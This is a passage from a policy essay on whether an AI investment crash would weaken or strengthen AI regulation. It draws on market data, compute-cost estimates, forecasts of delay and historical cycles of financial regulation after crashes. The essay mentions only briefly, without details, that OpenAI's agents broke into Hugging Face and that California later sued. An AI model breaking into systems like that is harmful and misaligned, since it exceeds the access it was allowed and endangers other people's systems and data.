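The disappointment over GPT-5 is a small test of Leicht's theory, though AI shares were still high at the time. Policymakers were asking him whether the model was a flop. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, declared the weekend after the release that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) gives his reasons. He said the warnings had assumed that one leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but the leading models scored about the same, overtook one another and were becoming more specialised. Those facts count against one developer suddenly pulling ahead, but not against several developers building dangerous models at once.

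The setback did not last. California's governor signed SB 53 seven weeks after Sacks's statement. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears about AI safety, and Thompson reports that dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere then called for new safety rules. The newsletter ChinaTalk, introducing a later interview with Leicht, described AI as a far more prominent political issue than it had been six months before. But voters had lost no money over GPT-5, and better models soon followed. A crash that wiped out savings would probably do more lasting harm to the experts' reputations.

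Opponents of regulation have already attacked those reputations without a crash. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a campaign that followed the resignation, in which social media accounts accused people who warn about AI of taking part in a paid influence operation. The accusation persuaded several politicians and, Johnston says, the White House. Johnston, himself a critic of the industry, traces much of the campaign to industry insiders and political groups. All this happened before the Nasdaq reached its October record. A crash would let the same opponents add that the advocates had been wrong.

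### What falling share prices reveal about AI

Leicht's theory depends on officials treating share prices as a measure of the technology. They have some reason to, because progress is getting harder to see. A reader of Leicht's essay commented that once a model can do a task that takes an expert a whole day, most people will hardly notice when it can do one that takes two days. Share prices are easier to follow, and when AI shares fell in June 2026, some readers of Marcus's newsletter took the drop as confirmation that language models are a dead end.

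But share prices also depend on interest rates and debt. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 billion a year indefinitely. If they want a 5% return, the company is worth $200 billion. If interest rates rise and they want 6%, its value falls to $167 billion, although its product hasn't changed. If the company owes $100 billion, the value of its shares falls from $100 billion to $67 billion, a loss of a third.

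Much of the autumn 2026 fall seems to have come from causes like these. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) listed higher interest rates and doubts about financing among the causes. In *The AI Selloff Is a Debt Story* (2026), the investor Peter Diamandis explained the October losses the same way, noting that some of CoreWeave's bonds were yielding 15% to 16%, which means that lenders saw a serious risk of default. He also observed that within a month the conversation had moved from how fast AI was advancing to whether the industry was about to collapse. This is the change of mood Leicht predicted, and it came from a debt problem at companies that mostly rent out chips.

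Investors sometimes sell because they think AI will be too capable. In February 2026 a small research firm, Citrini, published a scenario in which AI agents replace so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) linked that week's market dip partly to the post. Fortune (2026) reported that month that investors feared both that AI would ruin existing businesses and that spending on it would never pay off. It quoted the complaint that "those two things can't be true at the same time".

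Software companies can lose sales to AI even while AI developers fail to recover what they spent. If several developers sell equally good models, competition pushes prices down towards cost, and customers use the cheap AI in place of software they used to buy. Sacks's observation that the leading models score about the same is therefore a better reason to doubt the developers' profits than to doubt the technology.

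A crash would reasonably suggest that the technology was weak if revenue fell because customers had tried the models and found they couldn't do the work. In that case customers would cancel contracts, usage would stay low even after price cuts, and new models would do little better than old ones on fresh tests. Something like this happened in the late 1980s. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists, and many found them brittle and expensive to maintain. The evidence was mixed even then, because the makers of specialised AI computers also lost out to cheaper general-purpose machines.

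The strongest evidence for this view in 2026 is two months of flat revenue at OpenAI. The models may have disappointed customers, but customers may also have gone to a rival or paid less for the same work. Poor sales also wouldn't prove that a model was safe. A model that fails one time in ten is useless for processing insurance claims but could still help a hacker, who can try a hundred times and needs only one success.

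### Blaming the rules for the losses

The 2026 share falls also produced an argument that Leicht did not foresee, that regulation itself causes the crash. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq fell 147 points on the Monday after AI executives called for slower development in September, a drop of well under 1%. But AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) described optimism about AI as the main cause of the past year's market gains, so a real slowdown would threaten the savings of many people who have never thought about AI policy.

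President Trump used the argument after the 5 November fall, telling voters that the market had crashed because the Democrats had done well in the midterms and that "you only have yourselves to blame". *Trump says voters should blame themselves for stock market rout* (Berkowitz, 2026) confirms that investors were nervous about newly elected candidates who had campaigned on restricting AI. Reuters also cites UBS analysts' estimate that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity the US is expected to add in 2028.

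The election caused at most part of the losses. The broad market rallied the day after the vote, and Trump claimed credit for the rally. Shares in CoreWeave and the neocloud Nebius had each already fallen more than 30% in the month to 30 October, four days before election day. The restrictions that worried investors were also mostly about where companies may build data centres, not how developers test their models. A politician who blames "AI regulation" for the losses is unlikely to make that distinction.

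Sceptics such as Scherer think AI is overrated, which contradicts the argument Leicht fears, that AI is too valuable to restrict. After a crash, advocates of governing advanced AI would have to answer both arguments.

### Safety arguments that don't depend on share prices

The obvious reply is that a model's dangers depend on what it can do and who can use it. The hack of Hugging Face would have been just as serious if OpenAI had been worth half as much. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the leaders who warn of danger were doing so before they had companies, and that experts outside the industry are just as concerned. He is answering commentators who think that companies give these warnings to raise their share prices. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent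 disempowerment at 10% or more.

A survey of worried researchers makes it harder to dismiss the warnings as marketing, though it doesn't prove the researchers right. A crash would also remove the supposed motive for the warnings, since a company with no shares to promote gains nothing by frightening people. So warnings that continued after a crash would deserve more trust.

Part of the case does depend on investment, however. A long fall in investment would leave developers with less compute for training, so it would be reasonable to expect the most dangerous models to arrive later. Advocates who cited rising investment as evidence that AI was coming fast would have to accept falling investment as evidence of a delay. Todd, for one, estimates a delay of a couple of years. That would weaken the case for emergency measures, but it would hardly affect the case for incident reports, audits or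 tests of models that people already use.

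## The view that AI development and its politics would carry on regardless

Ramzanali, Ellen and Leicht disagree about who would gain from an AI investment crash, but all expect it to matter a great deal. Others think a crash would barely slow the technology, and that elections, accidents and lawsuits shape AI law more than share prices do. Albergotti (2026), in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown*, predicted that money will not be what derails AI. Someone can hold this view and still expect a crash. The economist Jared Bernstein told Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, that AI is probably a bubble but may also transform productivity.

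### Why computing would get cheaper

A data centre costs much more to build than to run. Suppose a cloud company pays $30,000 for an AI chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Spread over four years of constant use, the purchase comes to about 86 cents an hour, and electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour adds 11 cents. Leaving aside staff and buildings, the company has to charge 97 cents an hour to get its money back. But if demand collapses, it will rent out the chip at any price above 11 cents, because an idle chip earns nothing. If the company goes bankrupt and somebody buys the chip for $6,000, the creditors lose most of their money, but the new owner can keep running the chip at a profit by charging 30 cents an hour.

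Cheaper computing would help AI developers, who spend heavily on it. Anthropic earns $2.08 for every $1 it spends on compute, according to its share sale filing, cited in *I'm Not Convinced The AI Bubble Exists* (Raso, 2026). Developers can also cut training and research at short notice, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out to Ellen. A developer in trouble could therefore stop training new models, keep selling old ones and rent chips at the lower price. If it failed anyway, a larger company would probably take over its models and staff. Leicht expects many researchers to stay in the field because they are "missionaries not mercenaries".

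However, a developer that had agreed to pay 2026 prices would still owe them after prices fell, unless its suppliers renegotiated or a bankruptcy court released it. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate.

Nesov's point about training budgets also complicates the view that a crash would leave the technology unaffected. A developer can most easily cut the spending that produces its next model, so it could survive a crash comfortably by giving up much of its research.

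The effect would take time to appear, though. Replying to a reader of his 2024 warning, Todd said past investment had already "baked in" a lot of the growth in compute, so cuts might take a couple of years to show. By then, new advances might have brought investors back. Leicht thinks all the compute needed for human-level AI is arguably already in the pipeline. Chip designs also take years. When Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, amid a scandal that drew attention to how the company financed its customers, the investor Paul Kedrosky expected little short-term change because years of products were already in the works. Thompson (2026) notes in *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?* that Kedrosky is a prominent pessimist about the AI bubble.

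### The fibre networks built before 2001

The usual precedent for cheap compute is the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid during the dot-com boom. They expected demand that did not arrive for many years, and in the early 2000s more than 95% of the fibre was unused, according to Thompson. Engineers had added to the glut by learning to send many colours of light down a single strand, which multiplied the capacity of existing cable.

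The prices of networks and bandwidth collapsed. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, listed $22 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and a Singapore company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million the following year. William Norton, who tracked wholesale internet prices, put them at about $675 a month per megabit per second in 2000, $120 in 2003 and $5 in 2010. Newcomers bought fibre at bargain prices and used it for decades, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. YouTube, which depended on cheap bandwidth, launched in 2005.

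The comparison with fibre holds up well for people who want to use AI. If chips became as cheap as fibre did, businesses, hobbyists and criminals could all run today's models for very little money.

The comparison with internet cable works less well for progress at the frontier. Better transmitters made old cable more valuable, whereas AI chips lose value as newer ones come out. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University told the Bulletin's readers to expect little from "three-year-old chips at firesale prices", since the technology giants could still afford the latest ones. Internet companies could also grow for years without laying more cable, but AI developers have relied on more compute for each new generation of models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats that growth in compute as the key to progress.

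It is also unclear whether there is a glut yet. The cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip that first went on sale in 2022, rose by more than 50% between December 2025 and mid-November 2026, which Thompson takes as evidence that demand still exceeds supply. More recently, The Information reported in *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* that sellers have a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers and that rental rates are falling. Some AI hardware is sitting in warehouses until there is electricity to run it, according to Sterling (2026) in *Bubble or Boom?*. A bankrupt owner could sell such chips cheaply, but the buyer would still have to find the power.

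### What the next models would need

Raso argues that AI spending can fall without harming the industry. He puts spending at $1.9 trillion so far, with at least $3 trillion more promised, and most of it goes on data centres that companies only have to build once. Once they are built, he expects spending to fall sharply and leave a profitable business.

This is a reasonable description of a company that sells the models it already has, but not of one trying to build much better models, which needs more chips as well as replacements for the old ones. The leading developers would also enter a crash in very different positions. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November, so it spent more than $2 for every $1 it earned. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. If investors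 stopped providing money, Anthropic could nearly pay for its current operations out of sales, but not for the expansion it has promised. OpenAI would have to halve its spending or find a rescuer.

Some of the missing money would have come from Nvidia, which has helped customers buy its chips with loans, guarantees and share purchases. Baker (2026, *Nvidia is Melting Down and Other News*) expects Jensen Huang's successor to face much closer scrutiny of these deals. Cloud and AI companies that relied on them would then have to find other funding when other lenders were also nervous. A contributor to the online discussion *Finance and AI Timelines* argued that developers could still pay for data centres out of growing revenue, but that this would "inevitably be much slower" than using investors' money.

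Spending growth might slow even without a crash. OpenAI probably has more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. On that trend, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. But Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and selling the product, which would push the date back to about 2035. If that is right, a crash would bring some of this slowdown forward, but part of the delay would have happened anyway.

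### How long the delay might be

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth in compute would do to AI. They measure progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. A developer can lengthen it by training with more compute or by finding algorithms that use compute better. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need compute too. They derive a simple relationship:

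*growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute*

The constant c equals γ(1 + λ/β). γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective training compute rises by 1%, λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up the search for algorithms, and β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

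Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members have the same design but different sizes. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line over about a 10,000-fold range, though it levelled off slightly at the top. They regard this as consistent with the theory but far from decisive. They then used OpenAI's spending projections, which keep to the old trend until about 2028 and slow down afterwards, to forecast progress. In that forecast, models reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

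They assumed that time horizons double every seven months, but progress has since been faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, models would manage a month of work, or about 167 hours, in the autumn of 2027. Much of the compute for that is probably already in place or on order, so a crash in 2027 would come too late to delay it by years, though it could still delay later advances.

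Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems will improve AI software so fast that progress stops depending on more chips. If this happened, a shortage of money for data centres would matter much less.

Researchers have also estimated how much deliberate pauses would delay advanced AI. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would put off the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's forecasting model to study a rule that would make developers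 wait before using a new AI model for AI research. They estimate that the rule would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) only modestly, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is nearly as good.

| Cause | Estimated delay | Milestone | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
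| Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using new models for research | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| Developers wait 60 days before using new models for research | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| AI shares fall by half | A couple of years | AI that transforms the economy | Todd |
| OpenAI's compute growth slows from about 2028 | 4 years | Month-long tasks, done half the time | Whitfill and colleagues |

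The rows are only roughly comparable because the milestones differ and Todd's figure is a personal judgement. The first row helps explain what kind of crash would slow AI. Developers would lose very little time if they cancelled one expensive training run but protected their research, and much more if they had to cut research compute for years. Todd agrees that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, and he notes that debt now pays for more of the compute than it did when he wrote his warning.

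### What governments could do with the time

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that society "may need the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI down.

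Extra time would help governments even if they hired no one. An AI institute with the same staff could test each model for longer if developers released fewer of them. Laws already passed would have time to take effect. Illinois's audits start in 2028, even if AI improves faster than legislators expected. If a crash delayed the models due in late 2027 by a year, the audits would have started by the time those models were released. Software companies would also have another year to fix the security flaws that the models could exploit.

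A delay caused by a crash would be less useful than one that governments had arranged. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If only American developers ran short of money, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. Chinese technology shares have also crashed, with the STAR 50 index falling about 40% from its mid-2026 peak by late October, according to Sterling, but it is too early to say whether Chinese developers' research has slowed. By the end of the delay, developers would have cheap chips and several years of new ideas, so if investors returned all at once, AI might make up much of the lost progress before regulators had adjusted.

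### Laws passed during the boom

The other part of the case is that legislators didn't need a crash to adopt rules on transparency and audits. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's signed SB 315 in July 2026. All three signed while investors were pouring money into AI, months before the Nasdaq's October 2026 record, even though AI companies had more money for lobbying than ever. Illinois's governor signed despite a fall of a fifth in chip shares that month.

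Share prices also explain little about California's AI legislation. In September 2024, during the same boom, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on advanced AI. He then asked a group of academics for a report, which legislators drew on when they wrote the narrower SB 53. This was ordinary politics, and work on the report and the bill continued through a sharp fall in US shares in early 2025 and the recovery that followed.

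The boom may still have affected what the laws demanded. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and the governor negotiated that down to $1 million before she signed. European lawmakers postponed some of their rules at the height of the boom. People who expect a crash to open the way to stronger rules could reasonably say that they would expect weak laws like these while the industry is confident.

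We also cannot tell from three laws passed in good times whether legislators would have passed them in bad times. Leicht could argue that the boom helped, because officials who saw hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI found it easier to believe that AI mattered.

### Elections, accidents and lawsuits

Elections are held on fixed dates whatever the market does, and in autumn 2026 politics affected share prices at least as clearly as the reverse. Thompson names four pressures that could together end the boom: Huang's resignation, higher borrowing costs, slowing revenue growth at the leading developers and fear that the midterms had strengthened politicians hostile to AI. Campaigners who won votes by opposing data centres will still have those voters if AI shares recover.

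Accidents depend on what models can do and how many people use them, and cheap computing would let more people use capable models. Four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public, the Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026. States can bring such cases without new legislation. The case might continue even if OpenAI went bankrupt, because American law suspends most lawsuits against a bankrupt company but generally lets governments keep enforcing laws that protect public safety and consumers. The state would have to wait alongside other creditors for any money it won.

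Proposals for new rules also kept coming while shares fell. On the last day of a very bad November for AI shares, Amodei called for laws that would require testing of advanced models by agencies or licensed outsiders, put independent evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous releases. Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei, supports all three measures. But these are only proposals, and Amodei had been calling for regulation for years, so they are better evidence of his persistence than of whether Congress would act during a crash.

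### The objection about budgets and attention

Before an accident leads to a law, investigators have to establish what happened, journalists have to explain it, and legislators have to find time for a bill. An investment crash could affect each of these steps even if it didn't change the number of accidents. Nearly all American states have to balance their budgets, so when tax receipts fall, governors and legislators soon start looking for cuts. An attorney general with fewer lawyers would have to drop some cases, and might prefer to pursue defendants who could still pay a fine.

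Elections would still take place, but voters would have different worries. If a crash caused a recession before the 2028 presidential election, candidates would probably talk about jobs and savings. They might attack AI companies for losing people's money but ignore what the models could do. A break-in by AI agents that would have led the news for weeks in 2026 might get less coverage if a bank were failing at the same time.

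These objections are much weaker for a sector crash, because most states would keep most of their revenue and legislators would have little else to distract them. It is therefore fairly plausible that AI politics would carry on regardless after a sector crash, but doubtful after an economy-wide one.

An economy-wide crash could also slow governments before it slowed AI. If Todd is right that investment cuts take a couple of years to affect the models, developers would keep releasing better models during that time, trained on compute they had ordered before the crash. Meanwhile, legislators would be dealing with unemployment and falling tax receipts.

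## Whether rules made after past crashes lasted

A crash would strengthen AI oversight in the long term only if legislators passed new rules afterward and those rules survived the next boom. Finance has the longest record on both points, since governments have been rewriting the rules for banks and stock markets after crashes for three centuries. Legislators have usually acted, but their rules have often failed to last, though a few stayed in force for many decades.

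### Dagher's ten booms and busts

In *Regulatory Cycles*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Dagher (2018) examined ten booms and busts, beginning with the South Sea Bubble of 1720. For each one, he asked whether the government had loosened its control of finance while prices rose and tightened it after they fell, a pattern economists call pro-cyclical regulation. He counted enforcement and supervision as well as laws, because a government can deregulate without repealing any laws.

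Dagher started from the ten great bubbles that Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber listed in their standard history of financial crises. He dropped three: the Dutch tulip mania, which did little economic damage; the French bubble of 1720, which closely resembled the British one; and a crisis in government debt. Kindleberger and Aliber had treated the property booms of the 2000s as one bubble, but he separated Ireland, Spain and the United States. He also added the British crash of 1825, partly to follow one country through two major crises.

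| Crash | What governments had loosened or indulged | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1720 | Members of Parliament took shares and bribes from the South Sea Company | Expulsions, confiscated profits, limits on share trading |
| Britain, 1825 | Parliament repealed the Bubble Act | More freedom to found large banks |
| United States, 1929 | Limits on banks' mortgage and securities business | Glass-Steagall Act and federal securities laws |
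| Japan, early 1990s | Banking rules that were decades old | Years of delay, then reform in the late 1990s |
| Sweden, early 1990s | Ceilings on lending and interest rates | Closer oversight, but liberalisation went on |
| South Korea, 1997 | Controls on the big conglomerates' borrowing and investment | Thirteen financial laws in one day |
| United States, 2000 | Investors' ability to sue over securities fraud | Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
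| Ireland, 2008 | Bank supervision, under a "light-touch" policy | A central bank with stronger powers |
| United States, 2008 | Mortgage lending standards | Dodd-Frank Act |
| Spain, 2008 | Regional control of land use and local savings banks | An overhaul of the savings banks |

In most of these countries the ruling party promoted the boom, grew friendlier with bankers and lost power after the crash. In South Korea, legislators refused to pass a package of financial reforms in November 1997, as a currency crisis took hold, because the ruling party feared the reforms would hurt it politically. An opposition leader won the presidency on 18 December, and on 29 December the legislature passed thirteen bills much like the ones it had refused. This looks like a very clear policy window, though the IMF, which had just agreed to lend the country a large sum, was also demanding reform.

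Dagher also compared countries' answers to World Bank surveys of bank regulation between 2001 and 2011. Countries where banking crises had cost taxpayers more tightened their rules more afterwards. If the same holds for AI, a crash confined to the AI sector would produce a weaker regulatory response than one that hit the whole economy.

The dot-com bust doesn't fit this pattern neatly. By Dagher's account, it left the banks unharmed and had little or no effect on elections, yet Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which some scholars consider the most important improvement in securities regulation since the 1930s. Congress probably acted more because of fraud than because of the losses. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and in June 2002 the telecoms company WorldCom admitted it had hidden billions of dollars of costs. President Bush signed the law five weeks later. So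 a crash in one sector can produce a strong law if it exposes a scandal.

Sweden is the exception among the ten. It removed its ceilings on lending and interest rates in the 1980s, credit surged, and house prices then fell by 30%. Banks lost an amount equal to 12% of a year's national income on bad loans. The government and the opposition agreed on a rescue that guaranteed the banks' debts, took stakes in some of them and bought their bad loans. Afterwards Sweden supervised its banks more closely, made its central bank independent and kept liberalising. Dagher thinks there was less to reverse because much of the trouble came from an exchange rate the government couldn't sustain, and because Swedish supervision had not weakened during the boom. If he is right, the best protection against abrupt changes in AI rules is a regulator that supervises the industry properly while prices are still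 high.

Dagher's ten crashes can't show what usually happens, however, because he picked them for being spectacular. American share prices fell by more than a fifth on a single day in October 1987, and Congress responded with little more than a modest law on trading in 1990. A list that included such cases would show a weaker link between crashes and laws. Regulation is also hard to measure. Dagher relied mostly on historians' judgements, and the figures he found could mislead. For instance, the Irish central bank's staffing costs kept rising during the boom, while the government was advertising its light-touch regulation.

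All ten cases also concern financial regulation, so we can't learn from them whether crashes make governments stricter about the safety of an industry's products, which matters most for advanced AI.

### The Bubble Act, 1720 to 1825

The longest-lived rule in Dagher's collection is Britain's Bubble Act, which Parliament passed in June 1720 at the urging of the South Sea Company. Britain had founded the company in 1711 to trade with South America, but Spain controlled the continent and the company mostly handled government debt. In 1720, after bribing politicians, it won the right to convert the rest of the national debt into its own shares. Its share price rose from £120 in January to about £550 in early June. Other promoters rushed to launch companies, some of them absurd, and the South Sea Company feared that they would draw investors away. The act required new joint-stock companies, meaning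 businesses with many shareholders who could trade their shares, to get Parliament's approval. Existing ones had to keep to the activities named in their charters.

The Attorney General then prosecuted three of the rival companies. This frightened investors so much that the South Sea Company's own shares fell with the rest. By September its banker had failed. Parliament expelled the Chancellor of the Exchequer and four of the company's directors who sat in the Commons, and confiscated the directors' profits.

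Parliament passed the Bubble Act during the boom, to protect the boom's biggest company. Dagher's dates rule out the common account, which the law professor John Coffee (2018) gives in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, that an infuriated Parliament passed it in reaction to the crash. The crash explains why later governments, which distrusted share dealing, kept the law even though its original backers were in disgrace.

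The Bubble Act remained in force for 105 years. Some historians think it deprived British industry of capital, while others doubt that it still restrained anyone by the early nineteenth century. During another boom in the early 1820s, British investors bought the bonds of newly independent Latin American states and the shares of mining companies, and one Scottish adventurer raised £600,000 for a country that did not exist. Companies recruited members of Parliament as directors. When some legislators called for stricter enforcement of the Act in March 1825, colleagues with money in the new companies opposed them, and in June Parliament repealed it. A panic followed in the last months of the year, and by the end of 1826 nearly a tenth of English banks had failed.

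Parliament responded to that crash by removing a restriction. It blamed the Bank of England, whose monopoly had kept other banks small and weak, and in 1826 it allowed large banks with many shareholders to open more than 65 miles from London. After an AI crash, legislators who blamed a lack of competition might well ease the rules for new developers likewise.

The Bubble Act is also a warning about licensing. The South Sea Company wanted new companies to need Parliament's approval because this would keep out its rivals, and critics suspect large AI developers of the same motive when they call for licences. The Act lasted a century, but that does not show it was a good rule.

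### Coffee's regulatory sine curve

Coffee, who teaches at Columbia, calls the rise and fall of financial rules the "regulatory sine curve". In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* he explains it with the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. For example, a bank will hire lobbyists to fight a rule that would cost it a billion dollars, but depositors who would each gain ten dollars from the rule won't read it.

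In ordinary times, the banks mostly get their way. A crash makes millions of people angry at once, which makes it worthwhile for an ambitious politician to organise them, and Congress passes a law over the industry's objections. The public then loses interest while agencies are still writing the detailed rules, and the industry's lawyers are involved in every draft. The rules end up weaker than legislators intended, or are never issued. Enforcement slackens, and finally Congress itself cuts the law back, usually with little publicity.

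Most of Sarbanes-Oxley survived, but regulators and Congress weakened its rule on internal controls. The law set up a board to oversee auditors, protected corporate whistleblowers and required an outside auditor to vouch for each listed company's internal controls. In 2004 the board interpreted that last duty as a full audit, which was very expensive for small companies. The board relaxed the standard in 2006, and in 2012 Congress exempted many newly listed companies. According to Dagher, the 2008 crisis helped the law survive by ending any appetite for repeal, which business groups and prominent politicians had campaigned for in the mid to late 2000s.

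One smaller part of Sarbanes-Oxley matters for AI. Because Enron had hidden debts in separate entities, the law made listed companies disclose such arrangements, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required a separate section for them in company reports. In November 2020 the SEC dropped the separate section and told companies to cover the subject in their general discussion instead. A few years later, technology companies were using separate entities to finance data centres. These arrangements are legal and differ from Enron's, but the SEC's change made them a little harder for investors to find.

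Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 after the financial crisis, and parts of it were weakened within a decade. Section 956 told regulators to restrain bonuses that encouraged bankers to take dangerous risks. Regulators proposed rules in 2011 and new ones in 2016 but adopted neither. The Volcker Rule, which stops banks from betting on securities for their own profit, took effect only in July 2015, and regulators proposed loosening it in 2018. That year, Congress also raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion.

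Coffee accepted that the $50 billion threshold had been too low, but he warned that $250 billion might be too high. Countrywide, the mortgage lender at the centre of the 2008 crisis, would have fallen between the two. So did Silicon Valley Bank, which failed five years after his warning with about $209 billion in assets. The original rules might not have saved it, since the official stress tests (simulations of whether a bank could survive a crisis) had put little emphasis on the sharp rise in interest rates that ruined it.

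By contrast, the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 lasted until 1999, though regulators had begun to relax it in the 1980s. Coffee thinks the public understood it better than Dodd-Frank. People after 1929 knew which bankers they were angry with, and the law kept those bankers out of a particular business. Dodd-Frank was mostly about systemic risk, the danger that one big failure brings down others. Coffee concludes that preventing systemic risk "tends to be a political orphan", because few voters have an opinion about the right leverage ratio, and even the people whom the rules protect may complain when limits on risky lending make loans harder to get.

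Rules against catastrophic AI risk have some of the same weaknesses. The risk stays abstract until something happens, and everyone would share the benefit of preventing it, so nobody has a special reason to pay for lobbying. But voters may find it easier to picture an AI agent breaking into computers than a bank running short of capital, which would help the rules last.

Coffee thought Europe had escaped the cycle. By 2018 it had tightened its rules less than the United States, and more slowly, but it had undone far less. He attributed this to fragmented power. An American lobbyist needs to win over the president or the leaders of the dominant party, but in Brussels no single party or election can redirect the whole system, so winning over the French or German leader isn't enough. The EU's AI Act is a partial test of this idea, and the evidence so far counts against it, since lawmakers postponed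 the duties for high-risk systems before all of them had taken effect. However, they kept the duties for developers of the most capable models, and a delay is easier to reverse than a repeal.

### Romano's objection

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, studies much of the same history but worries about the opposite problem, that flawed rules last. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she argues that Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, before anyone knows what went wrong, so it adopts existing proposals that often fit the problem badly. Markets then change in ways nobody predicted, which makes the flaws worse, but the law stays because the American system makes any law difficult to amend. In *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2024), she calls the result a ratchet, with each crisis adding a new layer to already complicated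 rules.

Ramzanali advises having proposals ready before a crash. Romano's theory implies a problem with this advice, because the proposals that are ready are ones somebody already wanted for other reasons.

Coffee accepts that hurried laws have flaws, and gives the internal-controls audit and the $50 billion threshold as examples. But he argues that the industry gets the flaws fixed quickly and then keeps cutting, so the greater danger is that nothing useful will be left. Romano's view that post-crisis laws are nearly impossible to change is hard to square with Coffee's view that lobbyists severely weaken them within a decade. The two can be partly reconciled, because Romano is mostly right about statutes and Coffee is mostly right about how agencies carry them out. Congress has never repealed Dodd-Frank, for example, but regulators never put its section on bonuses into effect.

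Romano's remedy is the sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Romano and Levin (2021) argue in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* that it is useful because legislators know least just after a crisis and markets keep changing. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) adds that a review works better once people are calmer.

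Uncertainty is an even stronger reason to put expiry dates on AI rules than on financial ones, because a threshold based on computing power can go out of date in a couple of years. But public anger fades because prices recover, and the industry is strongest then. If Dodd-Frank had expired after five years, its renewal would have come up in 2015, when Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and most of them wanted to weaken it, so the whole law might have lapsed. Legislators could get much of the benefit of an expiry date with less danger by letting a regulator update the technical thresholds while the basic duties stayed in force.

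### Dodd-Frank in 2026

Dodd-Frank is still law sixteen years after it passed, but regulators are loosening much of the regulation that came with it. One example is the rules on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors are at risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) counted one final rule and five proposals since 2025. Together they would lower the core capital that banks must hold by 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank.

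In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, regulators proposed raising the capital requirement for banks with more than $100 billion of assets by 9%. In March 2026, their successors proposed an increase of only 1.6%, limited to the largest banks, along with other changes that would more than cancel it. Schroeder (2026, *Bowman*) reported on 1 December that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a final vote by the end of the year.

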